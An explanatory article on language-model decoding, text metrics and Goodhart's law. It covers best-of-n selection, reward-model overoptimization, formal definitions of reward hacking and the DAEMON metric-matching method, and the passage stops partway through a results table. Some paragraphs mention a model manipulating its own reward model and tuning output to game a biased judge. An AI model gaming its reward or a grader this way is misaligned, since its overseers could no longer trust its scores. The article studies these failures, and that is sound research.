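# Tuning Language Model Decoding to Fixed Metrics: What Happens to Quality the Metrics Do Not Measure

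## How text is generated and scored

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose the tokens that make up the output. The same model can produce dull, lively or incoherent writing depending on how decoding works. Developers then judge the writing with metrics, which are rules or models that score a text or a set of texts. Decoding is easy to change and most metrics take little time or computation to run, so developers can readily adjust the decoding until the scores go up. They have to check separately whether the writing has also improved in ways the chosen metrics do not measure.

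### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. Suppose, for simplicity, that only five tokens can follow "The soup was too". The second column of the table shows the model's own probabilities (illustrative numbers, not measurements). The remaining columns show how three common adjustments change them.

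| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p with p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.54 | 0.771 | 0.369 | 0.60 |
| salty | 0.27 | 0.193 | 0.261 | 0.30 |
| cold | 0.09 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.10 |
| thin | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0 |
| purple | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0 |

Greedy decoding ignores the adjustments and takes the most probable token every time, here "hot". *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that it is still widely used. Greedy decoding can miss a more probable text because it chooses each token without considering what could follow. Suppose the most probable token after "hot" is "to", with probability 0.40, and the most probable token after "salty" is "for", with probability 0.90. Greedy decoding produces "hot to", which has probability 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.216, and misses "salty for", which has probability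 0.27 × 0.90 = 0.243. Beam search addresses this by keeping several partial texts at each step, extending all of them, and retaining the few most probable results. A beam of width two would find "salty for".

More probable text is not necessarily better. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in some machine translation systems, an exact search for the single most probable output often returned an empty sentence. The paper illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that result would be very odd. Beam search still works well for tasks such as translation, where the input largely fixes the output. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have mostly abandoned it.

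Those systems instead sample the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature (T) changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves them unchanged. At T = 2 the distribution flattens and "purple" becomes almost three times as likely. At T = 0.5 the leading token becomes more likely and the probability of "purple" falls almost to zero. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

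Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the table, "hot" and "salty" add up to 0.81, so with p set to 0.85 the method also keeps "cold" and discards the other two tokens. The related top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probability is spread. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together are sampled often enough to derail a text. Developers usually combine temperature with top-k or top-p.

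### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given model. Take the negative logarithm of each token's probability (its "surprise"), average over the N tokens, and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. For "hot to" above, whose tokens have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.40, it is about 2.15.

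Researchers apply this formula to both human and generated text. A low value on human writing means the model predicted it well, but generated text can score low simply because it repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages per method with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and measured perplexity and repetition. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy decoding scored 1.50, and about 74% of its passages ended stuck in a repeated phrase. Plain sampling scored 22.73, and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 scored 13.13. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that decoding should aim for the human value rather than the lowest one.

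KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q has moved from another, P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log( Q(x) / P(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the model's own probabilities is 0.11 for the top-p column in the table, 0.15 for the temperature 0.5 column, and 0.62 for greedy decoding, which gives "hot" a probability of 1. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them makes the top-p figure infinite, because top-p gives "thin" and "purple" a probability of zero.

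### The main kinds of metric

The simplest metrics count overlapping words. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the BLEU metric for machine translation. BLEU counts how many of an output's words and short word sequences also occur in one or more human reference translations, averages over the sequence lengths, and penalises outputs that are too short. A later metric, chrF, counts sequences of characters, so "salt" partly matches "salty". Word overlap can score a wrong output above one that is roughly right. If the reference is "The soup was too salty to eat", the incorrect output "The soup was too sweet to eat" matches six words out of seven, while "The broth had far too much salt in it", which is roughly right, matches only two out of nine.

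Trained quality predictors are meant to avoid this problem by learning from human ratings. One of them, COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), is a neural network that scores a translation using the source sentence and a reference. Other predictors use only the source and the translation, which is known as quality estimation (QE). Rei and colleagues tested how often metrics put two translations in the same order as human raters did. For English to German, their published correlations work out to about 62% of pairs for BLEU, 66% for chrF and 71% for the best version of COMET. COMET is an improvement, but it still put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, even though the test excluded pairs with close human scores.

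A story has many equally good continuations and no reference text to compare them with, so MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares whole collections of text. It gathers thousands of human and machine texts, converts each into a vector with a separate language model, and groups the vectors into clusters (500 by default). It then compares how the human and machine texts are distributed across the clusters, using KL divergence in both directions. This penalises both machine text that people would rarely write and human-like text that the machine fails to produce. To avoid infinite values, MAUVE measures each collection against a blend of the two. The final score lies between 0 and 1, with higher scores closer to human writing, and applies to the whole collection, not to individual texts.

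On web text, greedy decoding got a MAUVE score of 0.016, plain sampling 0.882 and top-p sampling 0.940. Pillutla and colleagues also computed the gap in perplexity between machine and human text for the same three methods. Greedy decoding had a smaller gap (11.3) than plain sampling (19.3), so it did better by that measure. Both metrics are reasonable, but a developer choosing between these two methods would pick plain sampling based on MAUVE and greedy decoding based on the perplexity gap.

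Language models can also serve as judges. A developer gives a model the text and instructions for judging it. This method is popular because it needs no reference text and works for nearly any quality one can describe, but it has fairly serious known faults. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, collects studies in which automatic judges gave higher scores to longer or more confident answers, or changed their verdict depending on the order of the answers.

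Gehrmann also asked several models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. A dedicated metric, trained on that kind of data, matched human verdicts better than any of the models did. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Gehrmann interprets this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, some of their agreement may come from making the same mistakes on the same texts, and does not necessarily show that they are reliable.

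Human annotation of errors is slower and more expensive. Trained annotators mark each mistake in a text and grade how serious it is. Rei and colleagues followed the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, counting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 10 for a critical error. They adjusted the total for sentence length and subtracted it from a perfect score of 100.

### Where a metric enters generation

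A metric can influence generated text without any change to the model. The mildest way is to tune a sampling setting. A developer generates text at several temperatures or values of p, scores each batch, and keeps the setting with the best score. Wang and colleagues describe the choice of temperature as mostly ad hoc experimentation. Because the metric determines only one or two numbers, there is limited room to overfit to it, but the chosen setting can still produce text with flaws the metric does not measure. Holtzman and colleagues could match the perplexity of human text with plain sampling, top-k and top-p, but at the matching settings, plain sampling and top-k had coherence problems that perplexity did not reflect.

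Steering goes further by using a metric to change the probabilities at every step. In reward-augmented decoding, one method that Welleck and colleagues describe, a scoring model rates each of the k most probable next tokens given the text so far. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × rating), rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and draws the next token from them. A larger β gives the ratings more influence. In the soup example, with k = 3 and β = 2, if "cold" gets a rating of 1 and the other two tokens get 0, the chance of "cold" rises from 0.10 to 0.45, ahead of "hot" at 0.37. A developer could use the same mechanism to steer text away from toxic language or towards a particular style.

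The remaining option is to leave the probabilities unchanged, generate several complete candidates, and use the metric to pick one. Best-of-n draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others, as measured by a metric. Both methods can select a candidate because it is good or because its metric score is too high. Welleck and colleagues warn that best-of-n can return an undesirable text with a high score, especially when n is large.

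### New test items and new metrics

A target metric is one that someone uses to choose or tune the output. A held-out metric is one that plays no part in choosing or tuning it. Held-out metrics are easy to confuse with held-out data, the more familiar machine learning term for test items that nobody used to build the system.

*Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that adjusts decoding until generated text matches human text on a chosen set of metrics. The method fits one coefficient per metric, once, on a small development set, before generating from new prompts. Testing on new prompts would reveal coefficients that happened to suit only the development passages. But if the same metrics grade the new output, the test cannot show whether the method has overfitted to the metrics themselves.

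Suppose an automatic judge gives extra points for length, and a developer tunes a system on 1,000 prompts until its answers get longer. Its answers to 1,000 new prompts will also be longer, and the score will rise by about as much. Metric bias is the part of the gain that comes from fitting the metric rather than from better text, and it carries over to new prompts. A held-out metric could expose this bias, but only if it does not also reward length. Two judges built on similar models, or trained on similar ratings, may well share the same weakness, in which case both scores will rise. A held-out metric is therefore more useful for detecting metric bias when its errors differ more from those of the target metric.

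### Goodhart's law and reward models

In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Later writers have distinguished four forms of the law. It describes a tendency without quantifying it, so one has to measure how much tuning a particular metric can withstand.

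The law applies especially to reward models, models trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Developers use them as a training signal or to choose the output in best-of-n. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are basically the same kind of object, because both take generated text and return a score for how good it is. The difference is that reward models are used to improve a system, while metrics are used to assess it. The two research fields have nonetheless developed separately, and fewer than 10% of the citations in their papers are to papers in the other field.

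To show what the two fields lose by working separately, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to identify the better of two translations. On hard pairs from English to Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, it was right only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o, so the results do not show that old metrics can simply replace reward models. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share their methods but not to merge. A central reason is Goodhart's law, which implies that a score already used to shape a system is weak evidence of how good that system is.

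## Why selecting on a score inflates it

Goodhart's law predicts that a score will become less reliable once someone uses it as a target, but it does not predict by how much. A simple model gives an estimate. Treat a metric M as the sum of a text's true quality Q and the metric's error E on that text:

M = Q + E

The error includes anything that changes the score without changing the quality, such as extra points for length. Nobody can observe Q directly, so applying the model to a real system requires human ratings or other outside evidence. Even without that evidence, the model shows what the inflation depends on.

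### Keeping the best of n candidates

Suppose a language model generates n candidates for one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest M. Assume that quality and error vary independently across the candidates and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves). Now take any property P of the text that is jointly normal with M. P could be quality, politeness or the score from another metric. It splits into a part that M predicts and a remainder that is independent of M:

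P = average P + ρ · σ_P · (M − average M) / σ_M + remainder

Here ρ is the correlation between P and M, and σ_P and σ_M are their standard deviations. Because the developer chooses by M alone, the remainder averages zero among the winners, just as it does among all candidates. The fraction (M − average M) / σ_M is the winner's score in standard deviations. On average it equals the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or e(n) for short. So the average gain is

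gain in P = ρ · σ_P · e(n)

e(n) has no simple exact formula. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.59 for n = 128. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates e(n) as (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives the same value.

Let quality and error each have a variance of 1. The metric then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and its correlation with quality is 1/1.41 = 0.71. With n = 128, the metric gains 1.41 × 2.59 = 3.7 points and quality gains 0.71 × 2.59 = 1.8, so half of the gain in the score is metric bias.

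A held-out metric can also overstate the gain in quality if its error is correlated with the target metric's error. Suppose its error also has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.6. The two metrics then have a correlation of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and the held-out metric gains 0.8 × 1.41 × 2.59 = 2.9. Better quality accounts for 1.8 of that gain and shared error for the other 1.1. If the errors were uncorrelated, the held-out metric would gain 1.8, the same as quality.

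Selecting on the target metric also unintentionally shifts unscored properties that correlate with it. If variety of wording has a correlation of −0.3 with the metric, its average falls by 0.3 × 2.59, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The average selected text is then less varied than about 78% of unselected texts.

| n | e(n) | Target metric | Quality | Held-out metric (error correlation 0.6) | Unmeasured property (correlation −0.3) |
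|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.64 | −0.17 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +2.00 | −0.53 |
| 128 | 2.59 | +3.67 | +1.83 | +2.94 | −0.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +4.58 | +2.29 | +3.67 | −0.97 |

Every column grows in proportion to e(n), which rises slowly. Going from 128 to 1,000 candidates takes almost eight times the computation and adds less than 0.5 to quality. Lowering n reduces the damage to the unmeasured property and the quality gain by the same proportion.

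The result depends heavily on how much the candidates differ in quality. Candidates from one model for one prompt may be about equally good. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 and the error still has a variance of 1, best-of-128 raises the metric by 2.9 but quality by only 0.6. Validating a metric on outputs from very different systems can therefore overstate how accurate it will be when choosing among similar candidates.

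*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a closely related identity, in which the fraction of any rise in the score that reflects quality is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). The proof requires that quality be normally distributed and that the error be independent of quality and either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range.

They also give an example in which selection picked an answer that the score overrated. They asked a language model "What is full of holes but still holds water?", used a small reward model to select answers, and scored the selected answers with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small model and 0.48 with the larger one. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 and −0.34. This is only one riddle, and the larger model's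 score did not keep falling as the number of answers grew. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored 0.95 and 0.55. The larger model therefore rated the pothole answer above the correct answer, a sponge, so it seems to make errors too.

### What averaging metrics buys

A developer with several metrics can select on their average, as some translation systems do. If there are k metrics, each error has a variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

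r + (1 − r)/k

The quality gain is then e(n) divided by the square root of 1 plus that variance. With r = 0.6, using four metrics cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.7, which at n = 128 raises the quality gain from 1.83 to 1.99. Sixteen metrics would raise it to 2.04, and it cannot exceed 2.59/√1.6 = 2.05 however many metrics are used.

The limit exists because averaging removes errors specific to each metric but leaves the errors they share. Two metrics with unrelated errors would give a quality gain of 2.12, more than any number of metrics with an error correlation of 0.6. Enough such metrics would bring the gain close to 2.59, the gain from selecting on quality itself.

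Averaging also does not make a similar held-out metric more trustworthy. Suppose the developer selects on the average of four metrics and checks the result with a fifth, whose error has the same correlation of 0.6 with the error of each of the four. The fifth metric rises by 3.18, compared with 2.94 when the developer selects on a single metric. In both cases, the rise is 60% larger than the gain in quality.

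### The KL cost of best-of-n

Selection also changes how often the system produces each text. To calculate the KL divergence from the model's own distribution, line up all possible outputs from the lowest score to the highest. Drawing one output amounts to drawing a position u at random between 0 and 1, and best-of-n keeps the highest of n such positions. The chance that all n fall below u is uⁿ, so the winner's position has a probability density of n · uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has a density of 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density among the winners:

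KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because log u averages −1/n among the winners. For n = 128, the result is 4.85 − 0.99 = 3.86 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. The calculation treats positions as continuous, but a language model can produce the same text twice. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n gets. The formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. At n = 128, that is about 0.03 if no output has a probability above one in a million. Long answers usually meet that condition, but one-word answers may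 not.

The KL divergence from best-of-n selection does not depend on how good the metric is. Suppose a developer gave every possible text a fixed random number and kept whichever of 128 long answers had the highest one. The KL divergence would still be about 3.86 nats, but the answers would be no better on average. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because they found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get similar results.

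KL limits side effects on a normally distributed property, whose average can shift by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, or about 2.8 here. Properties with more frequent extreme values may have no such limit.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The calculations so far cover only one way a metric can mislead. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

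The table above shows regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for its errors, so the highest-scoring of 128 translations will tend to be better than average, but its score will also tend to overstate its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nonetheless calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the worked example, halving the gain in the score gives an accurate estimate of quality, but the same candidate still ranks first, so the correction does not improve the text.

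Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the metric's usual relationship with quality breaks down. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. The breakdown may occur because the metric oversimplifies the relationship or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp and might not show up in tests on ordinary text.

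Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with quality but does not produce it. Informative answers, for example, tend to be both longer and better. A developer who notices the correlation might block the end-of-text token until an answer reaches 300 words, which would make answers longer but no more informative. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to selecting longer answers from a set of candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for interventions and would class selection from existing candidates as regressional or extremal Goodhart. In decoding, their distinction roughly separates best-of-n, which picks from texts the model has already produced, from steering, which changes the token probabilities.

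Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. Suppose a public leaderboard ranks chatbots with a known automatic judge that overrates confident answers. A company could raise its rank by tuning its decoding to produce more confident phrasing, even if the answers get no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases that arise from incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" for a model that manipulates its own reward model, and thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do so. The other three forms can occur without anyone intending them.

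### When quality stops rising

In the normal model, quality rises with every increase in n. Gao and colleagues measured cases in which it eventually fell, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong for real reward models. The error may take extreme values more often than it would under a normal distribution, or it may depend on quality.

Extreme errors matter because they can decide which candidate wins. Suppose the metric from the worked example has a fault that adds 10 points to one candidate in 1,000, whatever its quality. With 16 candidates, the fault hardly ever appears, and quality still gains 1.2. With 128 candidates, it appears 12% of the time, and the quality gain is 1.6 instead of 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, it appears 63% of the time and decides the winner whenever it does, so the quality gain drops to about 1.0.

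If n kept growing, quality would recover, because several texts would have faulty scores and the better ones among them would tend to be selected. A heavy-tailed error prevents this recovery, because there is always a rarer and larger fault to find. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does under a power law.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when someone keeps only the texts that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. They proved that under heavy-tailed error, as the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining texts falls back to that of unselected text. The score keeps climbing while the gain in quality disappears. The theorem makes four assumptions:

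- Error and quality are independent.
- Average quality is finite.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed.
- Very high quality is sufficiently rarer than an equally large error.

A companion theorem covers light-tailed error. If error and quality are independent, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has a finite average but no upper bound, then the average quality of outputs scoring above the threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises.

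In an intermediate case, stricter selection beyond a certain threshold neither helps nor harms quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where they analysed quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an independent, exponentially distributed error. They call this weak Goodhart. Strong Goodhart is the harmful kind, where the metric and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers, which can happen with power-law errors.

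For errors with thick tails, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and quality. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For the metric in the worked example, with a correlation of 0.71, the formula gives 100%, which means no selection at all. Yet with normal errors, best-of-128 improved quality by 1.8 standard deviations at the same correlation. A developer therefore can't determine how strongly it is safe to select from a correlation measured on ordinary text alone.

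Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. A direct search for high-scoring sequences also found no extreme scores, although it could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which makes the decline that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably happened because error depends on quality.

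Kwa and colleagues illustrate such dependence with a metric that is accurate except on mediocre texts. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. For texts within one standard deviation of the average, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other texts it is zero. The metric is unbiased at every level of quality, and no error is heavy-tailed. But a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre text with a large positive error than from a text whose quality is above 6. As the threshold rises, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better texts in the noisy group are more likely to pass the threshold.) If the noisy group were instead the texts between −2 and −1, strict selection would give an average quality near −1, which is worse than choosing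 at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out two more cases in which quality and error are dependent. In the first, quality follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and the worst texts tend to get the largest errors, so selecting harder on the metric drives quality down to its minimum. In the second, quality and error are jointly normal, with any correlation between them. Selecting harder then keeps raising quality as long as quality varies more than the error does, even though the correlation between quality and the metric approaches zero among the top scorers.

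They call this fading benign, but it could mislead an auditor. In the worked example, the correlation between metric and quality is 0.71 overall and about 0.30 among the top 1% of texts. An auditor who examined only the selected texts might conclude that the metric was nearly useless, even though selecting on it had improved quality a good deal.

Limiting KL divergence from the original model does not rule out failure either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a metric's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some distribution over texts has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct it by raising the probability of scoring above t to about c/t. Texts above t then add roughly c to the average score, but as t grows they become so rare that the KL divergence approaches zero. If quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes. The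 result holds even if the metric's error and quality are not independent. It shows only that such distributions exist, and a given decoding or training method may never find one.

### When a metric cannot be hacked

A stricter approach is to require that raising a metric's average can never lower average true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a metric unhackable. The definition is relative to a set of policies (rules for choosing actions), which for a language model are ways of generating text. The metric is hackable if the set contains two policies that the metric and true quality rank in opposite orders.

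If the set contains every randomised policy, only two kinds of metric are unhackable: those that give every policy the same score, and those that rank all policies exactly as true quality does. Ranking individual texts correctly is not enough. Suppose there are three possible texts:

| Text | True quality | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The metric ranks the texts correctly, so best-of-n would never choose a worse text over a better one. But a system that produces A half the time and C half the time has a higher average metric than one that always produces B (1.5 versus 1) and lower average quality (1.5 versus 2). A developer who tunes decoding on average scores could therefore choose the worse system. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only high-scoring policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not remove the problem.

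For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, some unhackable metric exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to true quality. A developer who compares five temperatures is choosing from a finite set, so such a metric exists in principle, but it need not be BLEU, COMET or any other metric the developer has. If the temperature can vary continuously, the set is infinite but too narrow for the theorem about randomised policies to apply. Skalse and colleagues do not fully settle when such a metric exists for sets of this kind, but they give one example where it does and one where it does not.

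They use a cleaning robot to show when a metric can safely leave something out. The robot cleans each of three rooms fully or not at all, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the metric counts. A set of text metrics that leaves out factual accuracy would probably fail that test.

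The theorems assume a finite environment and a score that sums rewards for individual steps, so a policy's average score depends linearly on how often it reaches each situation. A metric that scores one text at a time can fit this description, but MAUVE does not, because it scores a whole collection at once. The definition is also very strict. It counts a tiny loss of quality as much as a severe one, and a hackable metric may never lead to hacking in practice.

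*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a metric is hackable if it correlates with true quality under a reference policy but the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference. If the reference is unselected output, selection with normal errors is not hacking, because quality keeps rising even though half of the score gain is metric bias. Selection with heavy-tailed, independent error is not hacking either, because quality only falls back to where it started. The metric that is noisy for texts between −2 and −1 is hackable, because selecting hard enough on it produces worse text than not selecting.

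## Matching nine text statistics to human writing

Best-of-n picks the output with the highest score, but for many properties of text the highest score is not the best one. People repeat themselves a little when they write, for example, so a text with no repetition would be odd. A developer can instead aim for the score that human writing gets. Ji and colleagues based their 2023 decoding method, DAEMON (Decoding As DirEct Metrics OptimizatioN), on this idea. They proved that matching human averages on any set of metrics also makes the model a better predictor of human text. Their experiments support the method less clearly than the proof does.

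### Finding the closest distribution

DAEMON starts with the model's own distribution over texts, p, and a list of metrics f₁ to f_K, each of which gives a text a number. It looks for the distribution q that solves this problem:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to: average f_k under q = average f_k over human texts, for every k

Many distributions meet the constraints, including some that produce only a handful of carefully chosen texts. Minimising the KL divergence picks the one that changes the model least. In slides for a 2024 conference, Ji and colleagues give the purpose of this term as "to avoid over-optimization". The solution is

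q(x) = p(x) · exp(−μ · f(x)) / Z

Here μ holds one coefficient per metric, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A negative coefficient makes texts that score high on that metric more likely, and a positive one makes them less likely. Reward-augmented decoding also multiplies probabilities by an exponential, but the developer chooses its strength β, whereas in DAEMON the metrics' averages on human text determine μ.

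No formula gives μ directly, so Ji and colleagues fit it numerically. They compute the human averages on 512 development passages, then generate a similar number of texts from the model and score each one. For any trial value of μ, weighting these texts by exp(−μ · f) gives an estimate of the averages under q. Gradient descent adjusts μ until the typical relative error falls to 0.001. The texts and their scores stay fixed, so thousands of steps take less than a minute.

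Drawing a text from q exactly is impractical because Z depends on every possible text. DAEMON approximates it by generating 25 candidates for a prompt and picking one with probability proportional to its weight, exp(−μ · f), whereas best-of-25 would always return the candidate with the largest weight. Since 25 candidates are few, Ji and colleagues generate them at a slightly reduced temperature (0.97 for Wikipedia and 0.99 for news) to get more good ones. The candidates are generated in parallel, and a text takes 12.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.3 for greedy decoding.

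### Why matching lowers the log-loss on human text

The log-loss of a distribution is the average of −log(probability) that it assigns to human texts. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss per token, so the two rise and fall together. Ji and colleagues prove that

log-loss of q = log-loss of p − KL(q‖p)

Their proof works by perturbing q slightly towards the human distribution, but the form of the solution gives a shorter route. Taking logarithms,

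log q(x) − log p(x) = −μ · f(x) − log Z

The average of the left side over human texts is the fall in log-loss, and its average over texts drawn from q is KL(q‖p), by definition. The right side depends on x only through f(x), and the constraints make the average of f the same in both cases, so the fall in log-loss equals KL(q‖p). KL divergence is never negative, so matching can't make the log-loss worse.

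If the averages differ, an extra term appears:

fall in log-loss = KL(q‖p) + μ · (average f under q − average f over human texts)

Suppose the only metric is whether a text contains a date, and that 20% of the model's texts contain one, compared with 50% of human texts. To match the human rate, DAEMON gives texts with a date four times the weight of the others. After rescaling, each text with a date is 2.5 times as likely as before, and each text without one is 0.625 times as likely. Human texts split evenly between the two groups, so the log-loss falls by ½ log 2.5 + ½ log 0.625 = 0.22 nats.

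Suppose a developer treats dates as a sign of quality and raises the rate to 95%. Texts with a date become 4.75 times as likely, and texts without one become one-sixteenth as likely. Because half of human texts have no date, the log-loss rises by 0.61 nats.

| Share of generated texts with a date | KL(q‖p) | Change in log-loss on human text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (untuned model) | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.06 | −0.18 |
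| 50% (human rate) | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 65% | 0.48 | −0.18 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.34 | +0.61 |

Slightly overshooting the human average does little harm. Past 80%, the tuned model predicts human text worse than the untuned one, even though its score on the date metric keeps rising. The main difference between matching a metric and maximising it is that a developer who maximises has no point at which to stop, and the guarantee holds only at the human average.

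The proof also shows that q never gives a human text zero probability, whereas top-p sampling does so whenever the text contains a token outside the set it keeps. The perplexity of top-p sampling on human text is therefore usually infinite.

### Results on GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B

Ji and colleagues tested DAEMON on two older models, GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-6.7B (Meta, 2022). Neither was trained to follow instructions. Each model continued the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, up to 256 tokens in total.

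There are nine target metrics. Three are the percentages of two-, three- and four-token sequences that duplicate another in the same text. Three more are the percentages of tokens that already occurred within the previous 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Diversity is the product of the unrepeated shares from the first three, so seven of the nine metrics measure repetition in some form. Coherence is the similarity between the prompt and the continuation, as measured by the embedding model SimCSE. The last metric is the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 XL.

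On Wikipedia, the averages were:

| Metric | Human | GPT-2 XL, top-p | GPT-2 XL, DAEMON | OPT-6.7B, top-p | OPT-6.7B, DAEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 2-token sequences (%) | 5.82 | 5.51 | 6.28 | 7.69 | 5.89 |
| Repeated 3-token sequences (%) | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Repeated 4-token sequences (%) | 0.48 | 1.19 | 0.42 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Tokens repeated within 8 (%) | 5.77 | 5.98 | 6.59 | 6.48 | 6.19 |
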